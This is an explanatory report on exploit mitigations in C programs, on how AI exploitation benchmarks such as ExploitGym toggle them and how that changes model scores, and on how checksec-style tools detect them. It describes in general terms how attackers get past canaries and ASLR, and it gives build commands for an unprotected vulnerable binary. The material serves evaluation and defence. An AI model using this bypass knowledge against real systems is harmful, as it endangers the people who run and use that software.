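# Auditing and reporting the hardening settings of programs used to test AI exploitation

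## Memory bugs and the defences built into programs

AI developers and outside researchers test the cyber ability of language models by giving a model a program with a known bug and asking it to turn the bug into a working attack, which security researchers call exploitation. The difficulty depends on the bug and on the defences that the program's builders compile into it and that the operating system and processor apply when it runs. The same bug can be easy to exploit in one build of a program and very hard in another, so readers can't tell much from a success rate without knowing which defences were on.

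Most of these defences exist because C and C++ do not automatically check that a program writes only inside the memory it has set aside. A write outside that memory corrupts whatever was there, which is called memory corruption. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) cites Microsoft's finding that memory errors made up 70% of its security defects between 2006 and 2018, and a similar figure from the Chrome team.

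### A 64-byte buffer

One small function can show what each defence does. It is a shortened version of an example in MITRE's *CWE-121*, the entry for this type of bug in a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

```c
void save_hostname(const char *input)
{
    char hostname[64];
    strcpy(hostname, input);
    write_log(hostname);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies bytes until it reaches a zero byte, without checking the size of the destination. A name of up to 63 characters fits in `hostname` with its closing zero, but a longer one runs past the end.

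`hostname` is on the stack, the region of memory where each running function keeps its local variables. The stack also holds the return address, the place in the code where execution continues when the function finishes. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual layout on 64-bit PCs, where a saved frame pointer (a value that marks where the calling function keeps its variables) lies past the end of the buffer, followed by the return address. Compilers now often leave out the frame pointer, which puts the return address right next to the local variables.

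Suppose somebody feeds the function 500 letters. The letters overwrite the return address, the function tries to return to an address made of letters, and the operating system kills the program, which is called a crash. An exploit starts from the same bug, but the attacker chooses input that keeps the program running and makes it do what the attacker wants, in the worst case run arbitrary code. MITRE lists crashes and code execution as separate consequences of the weakness, and it can be much harder to achieve the second than the first.

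*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured that distance for AI models on 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. It split exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. In the main setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27 bugs but did not reach code execution on any. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had not yet been publicly released, triggered 37 and reached code execution on 18. Lee and Brumley criticise existing benchmarks for treating a crash as a successful exploit, which hides this gap. Scoring by crashes is also unreliable because most of the defences below work by ending the program, so an attack they stop still produces a crash.

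### What each defence stops, and what it leaves

The classic attack on a function like `save_hostname` puts machine code into the input and makes the function return into the buffer. NX ("non-executable") blocks this attack by marking the stack and other data memory so that the processor will not run anything stored there. An attacker can still overwrite the return address, though, and point it at code already in memory, such as a function in the C library.

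To reuse existing code, an attacker must know where it is in memory. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes the operating system load memory regions at random addresses on each run, so an address that worked in one run will probably cause a crash in the next. The main program's own code also moves only if it was compiled as a position-independent executable (PIE); otherwise it stays at a fixed address while the libraries move. Neither measure prevents the overflow. MITRE notes that attackers frequently get around randomisation by using a second bug that discloses memory addresses.

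A stack canary is a secret value that the compiled code places between the local variables and the return address, and checks just before the function returns. A continuous overflow from `hostname` has to change the canary before it reaches the return address, and the check then ends the program. On 64-bit Linux with the GNU C library, the canary also contains a zero byte. Because `strcpy` stops at a zero, even an attacker who knew the secret could not use this call to write past the canary and leave it intact. Depuydt and colleagues list the remaining attacks as writes that skip over the canary and leaks of the secret in programs whose copying routine does not stop at a zero. Compilers also add canaries only to functions that look risky. The basic option covers functions with character arrays of 8 bytes or more by default, and the "strong" option covers those with any local array, so `save_hostname`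 gets a canary under either.

A shadow stack protects the return address more directly. The processor keeps a second copy in memory that the program cannot modify with ordinary writes, compares the two when the function returns, and raises a fault if they differ. In `save_hostname`, this stops any use of a changed return address, however the attacker changed it. It does not protect other data on the stack, including the saved frame pointer. When Depuydt and colleagues tested both defences on a large collection of small faulty programs, the shadow stack alone detected significantly fewer overflows than the canary. The compiler's stack layout had a large effect on the result.

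FORTIFY acts earlier than either. With this option on, the compiler replaces certain library calls, such as `strcpy`, with versions that check the size of the destination. Here the compiler can determine that `hostname` holds 64 bytes, so the program aborts at the copy. FORTIFY does not protect copies when the compiler cannot determine the destination's size, or when the programmer wrote the copying loop by hand.

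The last two defences would do almost nothing to protect `save_hostname` as it stands, even when a report marks them "on". RELRO ("relocation read-only") protects the table where a program keeps the addresses of library functions. An attacker who overwrites an entry redirects the next call to that function. Partial RELRO makes some of the surrounding data read-only but leaves writable the part of the table that the program fills in as it runs. Full RELRO fills in the whole table at startup and then locks it. OpenSSF considers only full RELRO effective against overwriting of the table. An overflow running up the stack does not normally reach the table, so RELRO matters for bugs that let an attacker write elsewhere in memory. Even then, other stored addresses remain writable.

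Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks indirect calls, which are calls to an address that the program looks up while it runs. Clang, one of the two main C compilers on Linux, documents its version in *Control Flow Integrity*. This version compares the type of the function about to run with the type the call expects, and aborts the program if they don't match. `save_hostname` makes no indirect calls. If it called a logging function through a pointer stored near the buffer, and an overflow changed that pointer, CFI would block a call to a function of the wrong type but allow a call to one of the right type. Some writers also count the shadow stack as CFI, since it applies the same idea to returns.

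### Who switches them on

Compiler developers, Linux distributions and a project's own build script can all set these options. GCC, the other main compiler, is released by its developers with the hardening options off, and Linux distributions ship it with varying defaults. Ubuntu 22.04's version, for example, turns on FORTIFY at level 2. A project's build script can override any default, and OpenSSF advises developers to set the options there rather than rely on the toolchain's defaults. Red Hat's *Options for hardening code with the GCC* also recommends a minimum list of flags for developers to pass.

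| Defence | At build time | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| NX | Linker marks the stack as non-executable | Processor and kernel enforce the marking |
| Stack canary | Compiler option | C library supplies the secret value |
| ASLR with PIE | Compiler and linker options for PIE | Operating system setting for ASLR |
| RELRO | Linker options, one for partial and a second for full | Loader fills in the table and locks it |
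| FORTIFY | Compiler option, with optimisation on | C library supplies the checking functions |
| CFI (Clang) | Compiler option, in most cases with link-time optimisation | Checks run inside the program |
| Shadow stack | Compiler option | Processor, kernel and C library must all support it, and the loader must turn it on |

Programs on the same machine can have different hardening settings. A 2021 tutorial, *Identify security properties on Linux using checksec*, compares the system's `ls` command with a "hello world" program compiled without extra options. Both had NX on. `ls` had full RELRO and PIE, while the "hello world" program had partial RELRO and no PIE, although nobody had weakened it on purpose.

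The shadow stack has more requirements than the other defences. A program needs the right compiler option, a recent processor, Linux kernel 6.6 or later, GNU C library 2.39 or later, and a run-time setting that enables the shadow stack in the library. Ordinary programs on 64-bit Linux cannot use Intel's accompanying check on indirect jumps, because the kernel supports it only for its own code, according to the Linux kernel's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack* page.

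### How an AI exploitation test works

An evaluator who builds a test takes over most of these choices. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a typical test. The target is a program with a known bug, running in an isolated container or virtual machine. The agent, a language model that can run commands and read their output, receives the source code and build scripts, the compiled program, a description of the bug, and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit.

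To test whether an exploit works, the evaluators hide a flag, a random string that the agent cannot read with the access it has. For ordinary programs, the target runs as an unprivileged user, and a small helper program with administrator rights can print the flag. The agent gets the flag only if it makes the target run code that calls the helper. A second AI agent then reads the transcript and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes after this check.

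Wang and colleagues use 898 bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. They can switch individual defences on and off, and each defence can change a model's score. For ordinary programs, they recompile to add or remove canaries and PIE, and they change ASLR in the operating system. V8 and the kernel also have their own defences. V8's heap sandbox, which tries to confine the damage from a corrupted object to one region of memory, is a build option. A boot parameter controls the randomisation of the kernel's own address.

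The evaluators also had to remove sanitizers, debugging code that stops a program at its first memory error. Many of their bugs came from a project that builds programs with sanitizers. These are good for finding bugs, but they typically make a program run two to four times slower, which is too slow for released software. A target that still contains one is close to impossible to exploit, but not because of defences used in the real world, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt every such program without them. The name of Clang's option for CFI can be confusing because it begins with `-fsanitize`, although Clang's developers designed CFI for release builds.

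Lee and Brumley instead test agents on default release builds of V8 with its deployed defences on, and give them the patch that fixed the bug. A grading program checks each step, rather than a flag. For the lowest steps, it records whether the input reached the patched code, then compares how the vulnerable and fixed builds behave on that input. For the higher steps, it sets a fresh random challenge. For example, to show that it can read any part of memory, an exploit must return a secret number that the grader has just hidden in memory.

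The public learns of such tests from several kinds of document. Benchmark papers such as these two describe the tests. AI developers publish a system card, a report on safety and capability tests, with each major model; Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Developers also write separate posts, such as one on Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic describes running its models on roughly a thousand open-source repositories and grading the worst crash on five tiers, the highest being complete control over what the program executes next. Outside analysts also write about the results. The research group Epoch AI, for example, drew on exploitation scores in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

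### Two meanings of "mitigation"

In these documents, the word "mitigation" has two unrelated meanings. Security engineers use it for defences in the target, such as canaries and ASLR, while AI developers use it for measures that stop people from misusing a model. One online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses both meanings. On the page *Section 3*, the heading "Mitigations" covers classifiers that monitor user requests and the restriction of access to vetted partners. On the page *Firefox 147*, "mitigations" are the browser's sandbox and other defences, which the test left out. A sentence like "we ran the evaluation without mitigations" could therefore mean that the target lacked defences, that the model lacked safeguards against misuse, or both.

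In the main ExploitGym runs, both the target's defences and the model's filters were off. Wang and colleagues use separate terms for the two, and one of their results shows why the distinction matters. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had run a single command. Someone who saw only the resulting score of zero might attribute it to defences that the targets did not have.

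From here on, the target is the program under attack and the system around it. An exploit mitigation is a defence in the program or its operating system that makes a bug harder to turn into an attack. The target's hardening settings are the full list of its exploit mitigations, each marked on, off or partly on. A model safeguard is a filter, classifier or refusal on the AI model's side.

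## How much the settings change an AI model's score

An evaluator can measure how much hardening settings matter by giving a model the same bug twice, once with the exploit mitigations off and once with them on. Wang and colleagues did this with ExploitGym in May 2026. The best model's count of working exploits fell from 157 to 45, and every other model lost a larger share.

### The same bugs with the mitigations on

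ExploitGym includes 898 bugs, of which 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 are in V8. Wang and colleagues used only V8 bugs reported after its heap sandbox became a default, so that comparing results with the sandbox on and off would be realistic. The remaining 193 are in the Linux kernel, and some come from a Google competition in which people had already exploited them. Many of the other bugs have no known exploit, and some may be impossible to exploit.

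Wang and colleagues tested seven models, each inside a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each model had one attempt at each bug, with the mitigations off. They then retested each model on every bug it had exploited, this time with the mitigations on. The mitigations were canaries and ASLR with PIE for ordinary programs, ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and address randomisation for the kernel. In the kernel, they also stopped unprivileged processes from creating user namespaces, which give a process administrator-like powers inside a closed-off area and so let it reach more of the kernel's code.

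Each cell below gives the number of successes with the mitigations off, then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
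| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |

Across all seven models, 69 of 369 successes (19%) survived. None of the successes by Claude Opus 4.7 or GLM-5.1 survived, but these results carry little information because the models initially had only seven and four successes, respectively.

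Mythos Preview scored much higher than GPT-5.4 under equal settings, by 157 to 54 with the mitigations off and by 45 to 3 with them on. But if one report gave Mythos Preview's score with the mitigations on, another gave GPT-5.4's score with them off, and neither stated the settings, a reader would see 45 against 54 and conclude that GPT-5.4 was better at exploitation.

### Why no single correction factor works

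Models keep different shares of their successes when targets are protected, so multiplying a score from unprotected targets by a typical share doesn't reliably predict the score on protected ones. GPT-5.5 kept 17.5%, which would predict 27 successes for Mythos Preview (it had 45). Mythos Preview kept 28.7%, which would predict 34 successes for GPT-5.5 (it had 21) and 15 for GPT-5.4 (it had 3).

The mitigations therefore changed the two leading models' relative performance as well as their scores. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 with the mitigations off and 2.1 times as many with them on.

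Separate factors for each kind of software would not work either. In V8, Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, so Mythos Preview's lead went from 38 to 27 before to 17 to 3 after. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 kept 36% of its 22 successes and Mythos Preview kept 25% of its 12, but with so few successes the difference could easily be luck.

Luck may also explain some of the overall difference. If both models had the same chance of keeping a success, a gap as large as the one between 28.7% and 17.5% would turn up three or four times in 100, by a simple test that treats the tasks as independent. The V8 gap is harder to put down to chance, and a second benchmark, ExploitBench, which leaves V8's mitigations on, shows a gap in the same direction. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on Anthropic's security research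 site, that Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, counting runs in which the test software urged the model to keep going. GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to the news site The Decoder. The two benchmarks use different bugs and give the agent different help, so these counts are only roughly comparable with ExploitGym's 17 and 3. Still, somebody who had seen only the 38 to 27 result from unprotected targets would have expected much closer scores.

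The post by Cheng and colleagues also shows how easily writers can omit the second number. They state that the ExploitGym runs had mitigations off and give Mythos Preview's 157, but not the 45.

### What the re-run could not measure

Wang and colleagues re-ran each model only on the bugs it had already exploited, so the re-run could lower a score but never raise it. Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so some of the 157 exploits would probably have failed on a second try even with the mitigations off. The paper reports no such repeat. If Mythos Preview could repeat, say, 80% of its successes on unprotected targets, the mitigations would account for the fall from 80% to 29%, and inconsistency for the fall from 100% to 80%. A less consistent model would lose more exploits to inconsistency, which could explain part of the gap between the two leaders. Inconsistency is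 not a plausible explanation for most of GPT-5.4's fall from 54 to 3.

The figure of 45 probably understates what Mythos Preview would score if it attempted all 898 bugs with the mitigations on, because it might have exploited some of the other 741 on another try. The re-run also left out real cases of code execution in which an agent had captured the flag through a different bug from the one it was given. This happened 69 times for Mythos Preview and 90 times for GPT-5.5.

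The time limit also affects the score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per bug in a separate run, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Getting past a mitigation usually takes extra steps, so a two-hour limit may cut off some attempts on protected targets that would have worked with more time.

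Wang and colleagues also report only the combined effect of the mitigations, so the totals don't show how much each one contributed. In the kernel, for example, blocking user namespaces may make some bugs unreachable rather than harder to exploit. To measure the effect of ASLR alone, an evaluator would need runs with only ASLR on.

In one case described in detail, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line script that crashed only a debugging build of V8. On the release build, the script produced a harmless error message. The model identified the underlying bug, found a way to read memory it should not have been able to read, and eventually ran its own code. With the mitigations back on, it failed because ASLR kept it from working out reliable addresses and sandboxing blocked its later steps. Since there were at least two obstacles, turning off just one might not have made the exploit work again.

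### Where agents get stuck

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, looks more closely at the stage where agents fail. The researchers collected 28 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players attack programs that the organisers have made vulnerable on purpose. All the competitions took place after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3, and allowed each agent up to three attempts of 60 minutes. Two people with at least five years' experience of exploitation then read the logs of the failed runs and noted the last stage each run had completed.

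| Stage reached, out of 28 challenges | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned a randomised address | 15 | 18 |
| Gained a useful way to read or change memory | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The big drop comes at the third stage, where the agent has to get past ASLR. Claude Code had learned an address in only four of the 17 challenges it failed, and Codex CLI in two of 12. The agents often tried to skip this stage. In one challenge, Codex CLI gained control over where the program would jump next but had no valid address to send it to, so the program crashed. The agent had to redesign the exploit from scratch and ran out of time.

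Fujiwara and colleagues take this as evidence that ASLR and PIE still work against AI agents. It is weaker evidence than ExploitGym's, because they did not run the same challenges with ASLR off, and some of the agents that got stuck on learning an address might have failed at a later stage anyway. But it suggests a reason for ExploitGym's result. If agents most often stop at learning an address, a test without ASLR removes the hardest step for many of them.

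The researchers also gave the agents 120 minutes instead of 60 on the challenges they had not solved. Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23. This re-run has the opposite bias from ExploitGym's, because the agents retried only their failures and the totals could only go up. Extra attempts without extra time might also have solved some of the same challenges. Even so, Codex CLI went from 57% to 82% with no change to the model or the mitigations. Fujiwara and colleagues say that ASLR and PIE remain effective barriers even with longer time limits. Given that increase, this seems right mainly for the hardest challenges. Those involving the kernel or the heap (the memory a program hands out while it runs) stayed unsolved.

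### Payer's case against tedious mitigations

Mathias Payer, a security researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, argued in April 2026 in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that AI agents make tedious mitigations useless. A mitigation that an agent can overcome in two hours but not in one is close to what he calls tedious.

According to Payer, people in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report possible bugs, and many of the reports were wrong. An agent can run the program, see what happened and try again. Payer describes a chain of four agents. The first lists possible bugs, the second looks for input that reaches them, the third tries to trigger them, and the fourth turns the crashes into exploits that get past the mitigations. Each of these steps used to require a lot of skilled manual work. If a mitigation protects a program mainly by adding to that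 work, it offers little protection once agents can do the work easily.

The post has no measurements and does not list which mitigations are tedious. This makes the claim hard to test, because one could call any mitigation tedious once a model has beaten it. A testable version is that common mitigations, such as ASLR, canaries and the V8 sandbox, no longer reduce the best models' success by much.

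ExploitGym's results are evidence against that version, at least for the models of spring 2026. Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes when the mitigations were turned on, and inconsistency may explain some of that loss but probably not most of it. It is unclear how far the model falls short of a perfect attacker, since some of these bugs may be impossible to exploit with the mitigations on.

Payer's account of the mechanism has better support. In a second experiment, Fujiwara and colleagues took eight of their hardest challenges and showed each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, as one would expect if agents gradually overcome a mitigation by learning from their mistakes. Some of the exploits that survived in ExploitGym also relied on persistence, with agents getting past ASLR partly by guessing. ExploitGym lets an agent reset the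 target to a clean state and try again, so a failed guess does little to set it back. ASLR might be more effective on a system where a crash alerts somebody.

The share kept was also rising quickly, from 5.6% for GPT-5.4 to 17.5% for GPT-5.5. The tested versions of the two models are dated seven weeks apart.

Later models have gone further. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs with the V8 sandbox, ASLR and canaries on, Claude Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because the model remembered old bugs, so it also tested the model on 20 more recently disclosed V8 bugs, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a much higher rate of code execution than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

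One of OpenAI's tests gives a rough idea of how much the missing mitigations slow a model down. Astra had to find new bugs in a widely used browser and write an exploit that used them. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the mitigations in the released product. Astra adapted its exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. This is a single case, and Astra already had a working exploit to adapt, but the extra mitigations delayed it without stopping it, which fits Payer's argument well. However, the testing company Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on its fully hardened targets, so the argument does not yet extend to every defence.

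Payer was probably too early in calling mitigations "useless" but right about the direction. This makes it more important to report the hardening settings together with the limits on the agent. A mitigation that delays an agent by 12 hours will look impassable in a two-hour test and minor in a two-day one. The number of attempts and whether the agent can restart the target also affect how strong a mitigation looks. The most direct evidence for Payer's view would be a model that keeps nearly all its successes when the mitigations are turned on. Showing this requires evaluators to test with the mitigations on and off and publish both results.

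ExploitGym could provide this evidence for newer models. Astra scored 42.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. But OpenAI's description of the test does not specify whether the mitigations were on. The test also used a revised set of 869 bugs and limited the model's output instead of its time, so its scores are only loosely comparable with earlier ones. The 42.4% is evidence about mitigations only if they were on. In that case, Astra did far better than Mythos Preview, whose 45 surviving exploits come to 5% of the original benchmark, and Payer's claim would look much stronger.

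## How checksec-style tools read each setting from a binary

Anyone with a copy of a compiled program can recover many of its hardening settings from the file, even if the evaluator's report omits them. The usual tool for this on Linux is checksec, which the security researcher Tobias Klein first released as a shell script in 2009. It prints a line with one column per setting, with entries such as "NX enabled" or "Partial RELRO". *Building checksec without boundaries with Checksec Anywhere* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes checksec as widely used, from capture-the-flag competitions to general analysis of programs.

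Klein's script runs `readelf`, a standard program that prints the contents of a Linux executable as text, and searches the output for certain words. Anyone who knows the words can repeat each check by hand.

Linux programs use the ELF (Executable and Linkable Format) file format. An ELF file starts with a header that gives the file's type. Program headers list the segments, or blocks of the file that the system loads into memory, with the permissions of each. The dynamic section holds entries for the loader, which connects the program to its libraries at startup. Symbol tables list functions by name, including those the program imports from libraries. Notes hold extra facts, such as which processor features the program supports.

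### Settings in the headers

Checksec reads NX, PIE and RELRO most directly, because the kernel and the loader act on the same fields it reads. The rules here follow version 1.5 of the script, from November 2011, in Debian's copy of *checksec.sh*.

For NX, the script looks at a program header called GNU_STACK, whose only job is to state the permissions of the stack.

```
if GNU_STACK has read, write and execute permission:
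    NX disabled
else:
    NX enabled
```

In the output of `readelf`, an executable stack appears as "RWE" and a normal one as "RW".

The PIE check needs two fields.

```
if the file type is EXEC:
    No PIE
if the file type is DYN:
    if the dynamic section has a DEBUG entry:
        PIE enabled
    else:
        DSO (a shared library)
```

PIE programs and shared libraries both have the type DYN, since both have to work at any address. The script distinguishes them by checking for a DEBUG entry, which linkers put into programs and normally not into libraries. Debuggers use this entry to find the loaded libraries.

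RELRO has three possible results.

```
if there is no GNU_RELRO header:
    No RELRO
else if the dynamic section contains BIND_NOW:
    Full RELRO
else:
    Partial RELRO
```

The GNU_RELRO header marks the region that the loader makes read-only after filling it in. Full RELRO also requires BIND_NOW, which makes the loader fill in the whole global offset table at startup. The script checks for the header first because, without it, the table would stay writable even with BIND_NOW.

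The operating system controls ASLR, so the setting is not stored in the binary. When checksec examines running processes, it reads the kernel setting `kernel.randomize_va_space`.

```
0: ASLR off
1: the stack, libraries and PIE programs move
2: the heap moves as well
```

Wang and colleagues changed the ASLR setting in the operating system for their ExploitGym runs, so this part of their change would not have altered the target's file.

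For targets in the kernel, checksec has a separate mode that reads the kernel's build configuration and run-time settings. The results include whether the kernel has stack canaries and whether it randomises its own address. If the running kernel does not expose its configuration, Klein's script reads a copy from the disk and warns that the copy may not match.

### Settings inferred from function names

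A standard ELF file has no field for "canaries on". Checksec infers canaries from the name of a function.

```
if a symbol table contains __stack_chk_fail:
    Canary found
else:
    No canary found
```

When a protected function finds that its canary has changed, it calls `__stack_chk_fail` in the C library, so an ordinary program with at least one protected function has to import that name. Checksec-style tools look for this name. The result applies to the whole file and does not identify the protected functions. The version of checksec in the tutorial *Identify security properties on Linux using checksec* also accepts `__intel_security_cookie`, the equivalent name from Intel's compiler.

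FORTIFY also leaves function names in the binary, because the compiler replaces a call to `strcpy` with a call to `__strcpy_chk`. The script lists the functions that have a checked version in the C library, then searches the program for both the checked and unchecked names.

```
for each function with a checked version in the C library:
    if the program uses the checked version:
        checked = checked + 1
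    if the program uses the ordinary version:
        unchecked = unchecked + 1

FORTIFY     = Yes if checked > 0, otherwise No
Fortified   = checked
Fortifiable = checked + unchecked
```

The Checksec project's page gives this count for `init`, the first process on a Linux system. The C library had 78 checked functions. `init` used 13 functions that could have been checked. It used the checked form of seven, including `sprintf`, but not of the other six, which included `memcpy` and `read`. Checksec prints "Yes" for `init`, as it would if all 13 were checked, so the counts of checked and checkable functions are more informative than the "Yes".

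Checksec counts each function name once, so a program that calls `strcpy` in 50 places adds only one to the count. The counts also depend on the C library that checksec compares against. By default, this is the library on the machine where checksec runs, so a target copied from another system can get a different Fortifiable count. The user can avoid this by giving checksec the location of the target's own library.

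Klein's script has no check for Clang's CFI. The maintained version had added one by July 2019, according to a copy of its documentation on GitHub. A version of checksec in the Rust programming language, with source code on Docs.rs, uses this rule:

```
if the full symbol table has a name containing ".cfi":
    CFI found
if the dynamic symbol table has a name containing ".cfi" or "_cfi":
    CFI found
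```

The full symbol table includes the program's internal functions, and developers often strip it from a release to save space. The dynamic symbol table stays because the loader needs it, but it mostly lists functions shared with libraries. For checksec's control-flow integrity (CFI) results, the manual for the current version, openSUSE's *CHECKSEC(1)* (2026), uses the term "Clang CFI hints", which seems accurate. In *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel (2024) describe SeeCFI, a separate tool they wrote to look for CFI in Android, Ubuntu and Debian.

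### The property note

The compiler explicitly marks shadow stack support in a part of the file called the GNU property note.

```
if the note lists SHSTK:
    the program is marked for the shadow stack
if the note lists IBT:
    the program is marked for Intel's check on indirect jumps
```

A program is built from many object files, one for each piece of source code, and the linker keeps a mark such as SHSTK only if every object file has it. A single file of old assembly code can therefore remove the mark from the whole program. By contrast, one protected function is enough for a "yes" on the canary check. On Linux, a program without the SHSTK mark does not get a shadow stack. loqs (2024), in *cmd/asm,cmd/compile*, gives this as the reason the Go compiler should start writing the mark.

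Programs for 64-bit Arm processors have a similar note, but the settings in it have different names. BTI marks the valid destinations of indirect jumps, PAC signs code addresses so that the processor can detect changes to them, and GCS is Arm's shadow stack. In the Debian mailing-list thread *Replace -fcf-protection=full with -fcf-protection=return* (2025), a developer reads all three with one `readelf -n` command.

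Neither Klein's script nor the Rust version reads the note, and the current checksec manual does not list a check for it. Debian has another tool that reads it, a Perl script by Kees Cook called hardening-check.

### Where the rules differ

The source code in Debian's *hardening-check.pl* uses different evidence from checksec for several of the same settings. So does the Rust version.

| Setting | checksec.sh 1.5 | Rust version | hardening-check |
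|---|---|---|---|
| NX | On unless GNU_STACK is executable | On only if GNU_STACK exists and is not executable | No check |
| PIE | Type DYN and a DEBUG entry | Type DYN and a PIE flag | Type DYN and a PHDR program header |
| Immediate binding, for full RELRO | The word BIND_NOW | Both a BIND_NOW flag and a NOW flag | Any one of three markings |
| Canary | `__stack_chk_fail` in any symbol table | That name or Intel's, in the dynamic table | `__stack_chk_fail` among imported functions |
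| FORTIFY | Comparison with the C library | Any dynamic name ending in `_chk` | Comparison with a built-in list of 78 functions |
| Clang CFI | No check | Names with `.cfi` or `_cfi` | No check |
| Property note | No check | No check | IBT with SHSTK, or BTI with PAC |

For a typical program from a current compiler, the three tools should agree on the settings they share, but they can disagree on unusual files. If a file has no GNU_STACK header, Klein's script prints "NX enabled" and the Rust version reports NX as off. Which is right depends on the processor and kernel version.

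RELRO has a similar problem. If the only sign of immediate binding is the NOW flag, hardening-check accepts it, while the other two tools report partial RELRO. According to a comment in Cook's code, this marking "keeps changing". A published "full RELRO" result is therefore easier to check if the evaluator also names the tool and its version.

The label "CFI" causes more confusion because tools use it for different protections. Hardening-check prints "Control flow integrity: yes" when the property note lists IBT and SHSTK, while the CFI result in the Rust version refers to Clang's checks on function types. A program can easily have either one without the other, so the two tools could correctly give opposite answers under nearly the same heading.

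Hardening-check also requires both IBT and SHSTK. A compiler option discussed in the Debian thread protects only returns, so a program built with it would be marked only for SHSTK. The tool would print "no" for that program, even though it is ready for the shadow stack and ordinary Linux programs cannot use IBT anyway.

### The 64-byte buffer built twice

The function `save_hostname` from the start of this report makes a convenient test case. Suppose that a file called `host.c` contains it, together with a `main` function that passes it the first command-line argument and a `write_log` function that prints the name with `puts`. On a 64-bit PC with GCC and the GNU C library, these commands compile the file once with the defences off and once with them on:

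```
gcc -O2 -s -fno-stack-protector -U_FORTIFY_SOURCE \
    -fno-pie -no-pie -fcf-protection=none \
    -Wl,-z,norelro,-z,execstack \
    host.c -o host-off

gcc -O2 -s -fstack-protector-strong \
    -U_FORTIFY_SOURCE -D_FORTIFY_SOURCE=2 \
    -fPIE -pie -fcf-protection=full \
    -Wl,-z,relro,-z,now,-z,noexecstack \
    host.c -o host-on
```

Based on the rules above, checksec should print the output below. The real output also has columns for symbols and for library search paths stored in the program.

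```
RELRO       CANARY           NX           PIE          FORTIFY  Fortified  Fortifiable  FILE
No RELRO    No canary found  NX disabled  No PIE       No       0          1            host-off
Full RELRO  Canary found     NX enabled   PIE enabled  Yes      1          1            host-on
```

Each column comes from a field that one can look up with `readelf`.

| Column | `readelf` option | In `host-off` | In `host-on` |
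|---|---|---|---|
| RELRO | `-l`, `-d` | No GNU_RELRO header | GNU_RELRO header and BIND_NOW |
| Canary | `-s` | No `__stack_chk_fail` | `__stack_chk_fail` |
| NX | `-l` | GNU_STACK is RWE | GNU_STACK is RW |
| PIE | `-h`, `-d` | Type EXEC | Type DYN and a DEBUG entry |
| FORTIFY | `-s` | `strcpy` | `__strcpy_chk` |

Both programs have a Fortifiable count of 1, because `strcpy` has a checked version and `puts` does not. The `-s` option in both `gcc` commands strips the full symbol table, but this does not affect the canary or FORTIFY columns, because the imported names are also in the dynamic table.

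Without `-z,now`, and with a linker that does not add it by default, the second program would drop to "Partial RELRO" and its other results would stay the same. FORTIFY works only when the compiler optimises, so without `-O2` the program would import plain `strcpy` and checksec would print "No" for FORTIFY, even with `-D_FORTIFY_SOURCE=2` in the command. An evaluator who copied the settings from the build script would wrongly report FORTIFY as on, a mistake that checking the compiled program would catch.

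The checksec output has no column for the shadow stack. If `host-on` and `host-off` differed only in `-fcf-protection`, checksec would print the same line for both. `readelf -n host-on` should list IBT and SHSTK, as long as the C library's startup files are also marked with them, and `readelf -n host-off` should list neither.

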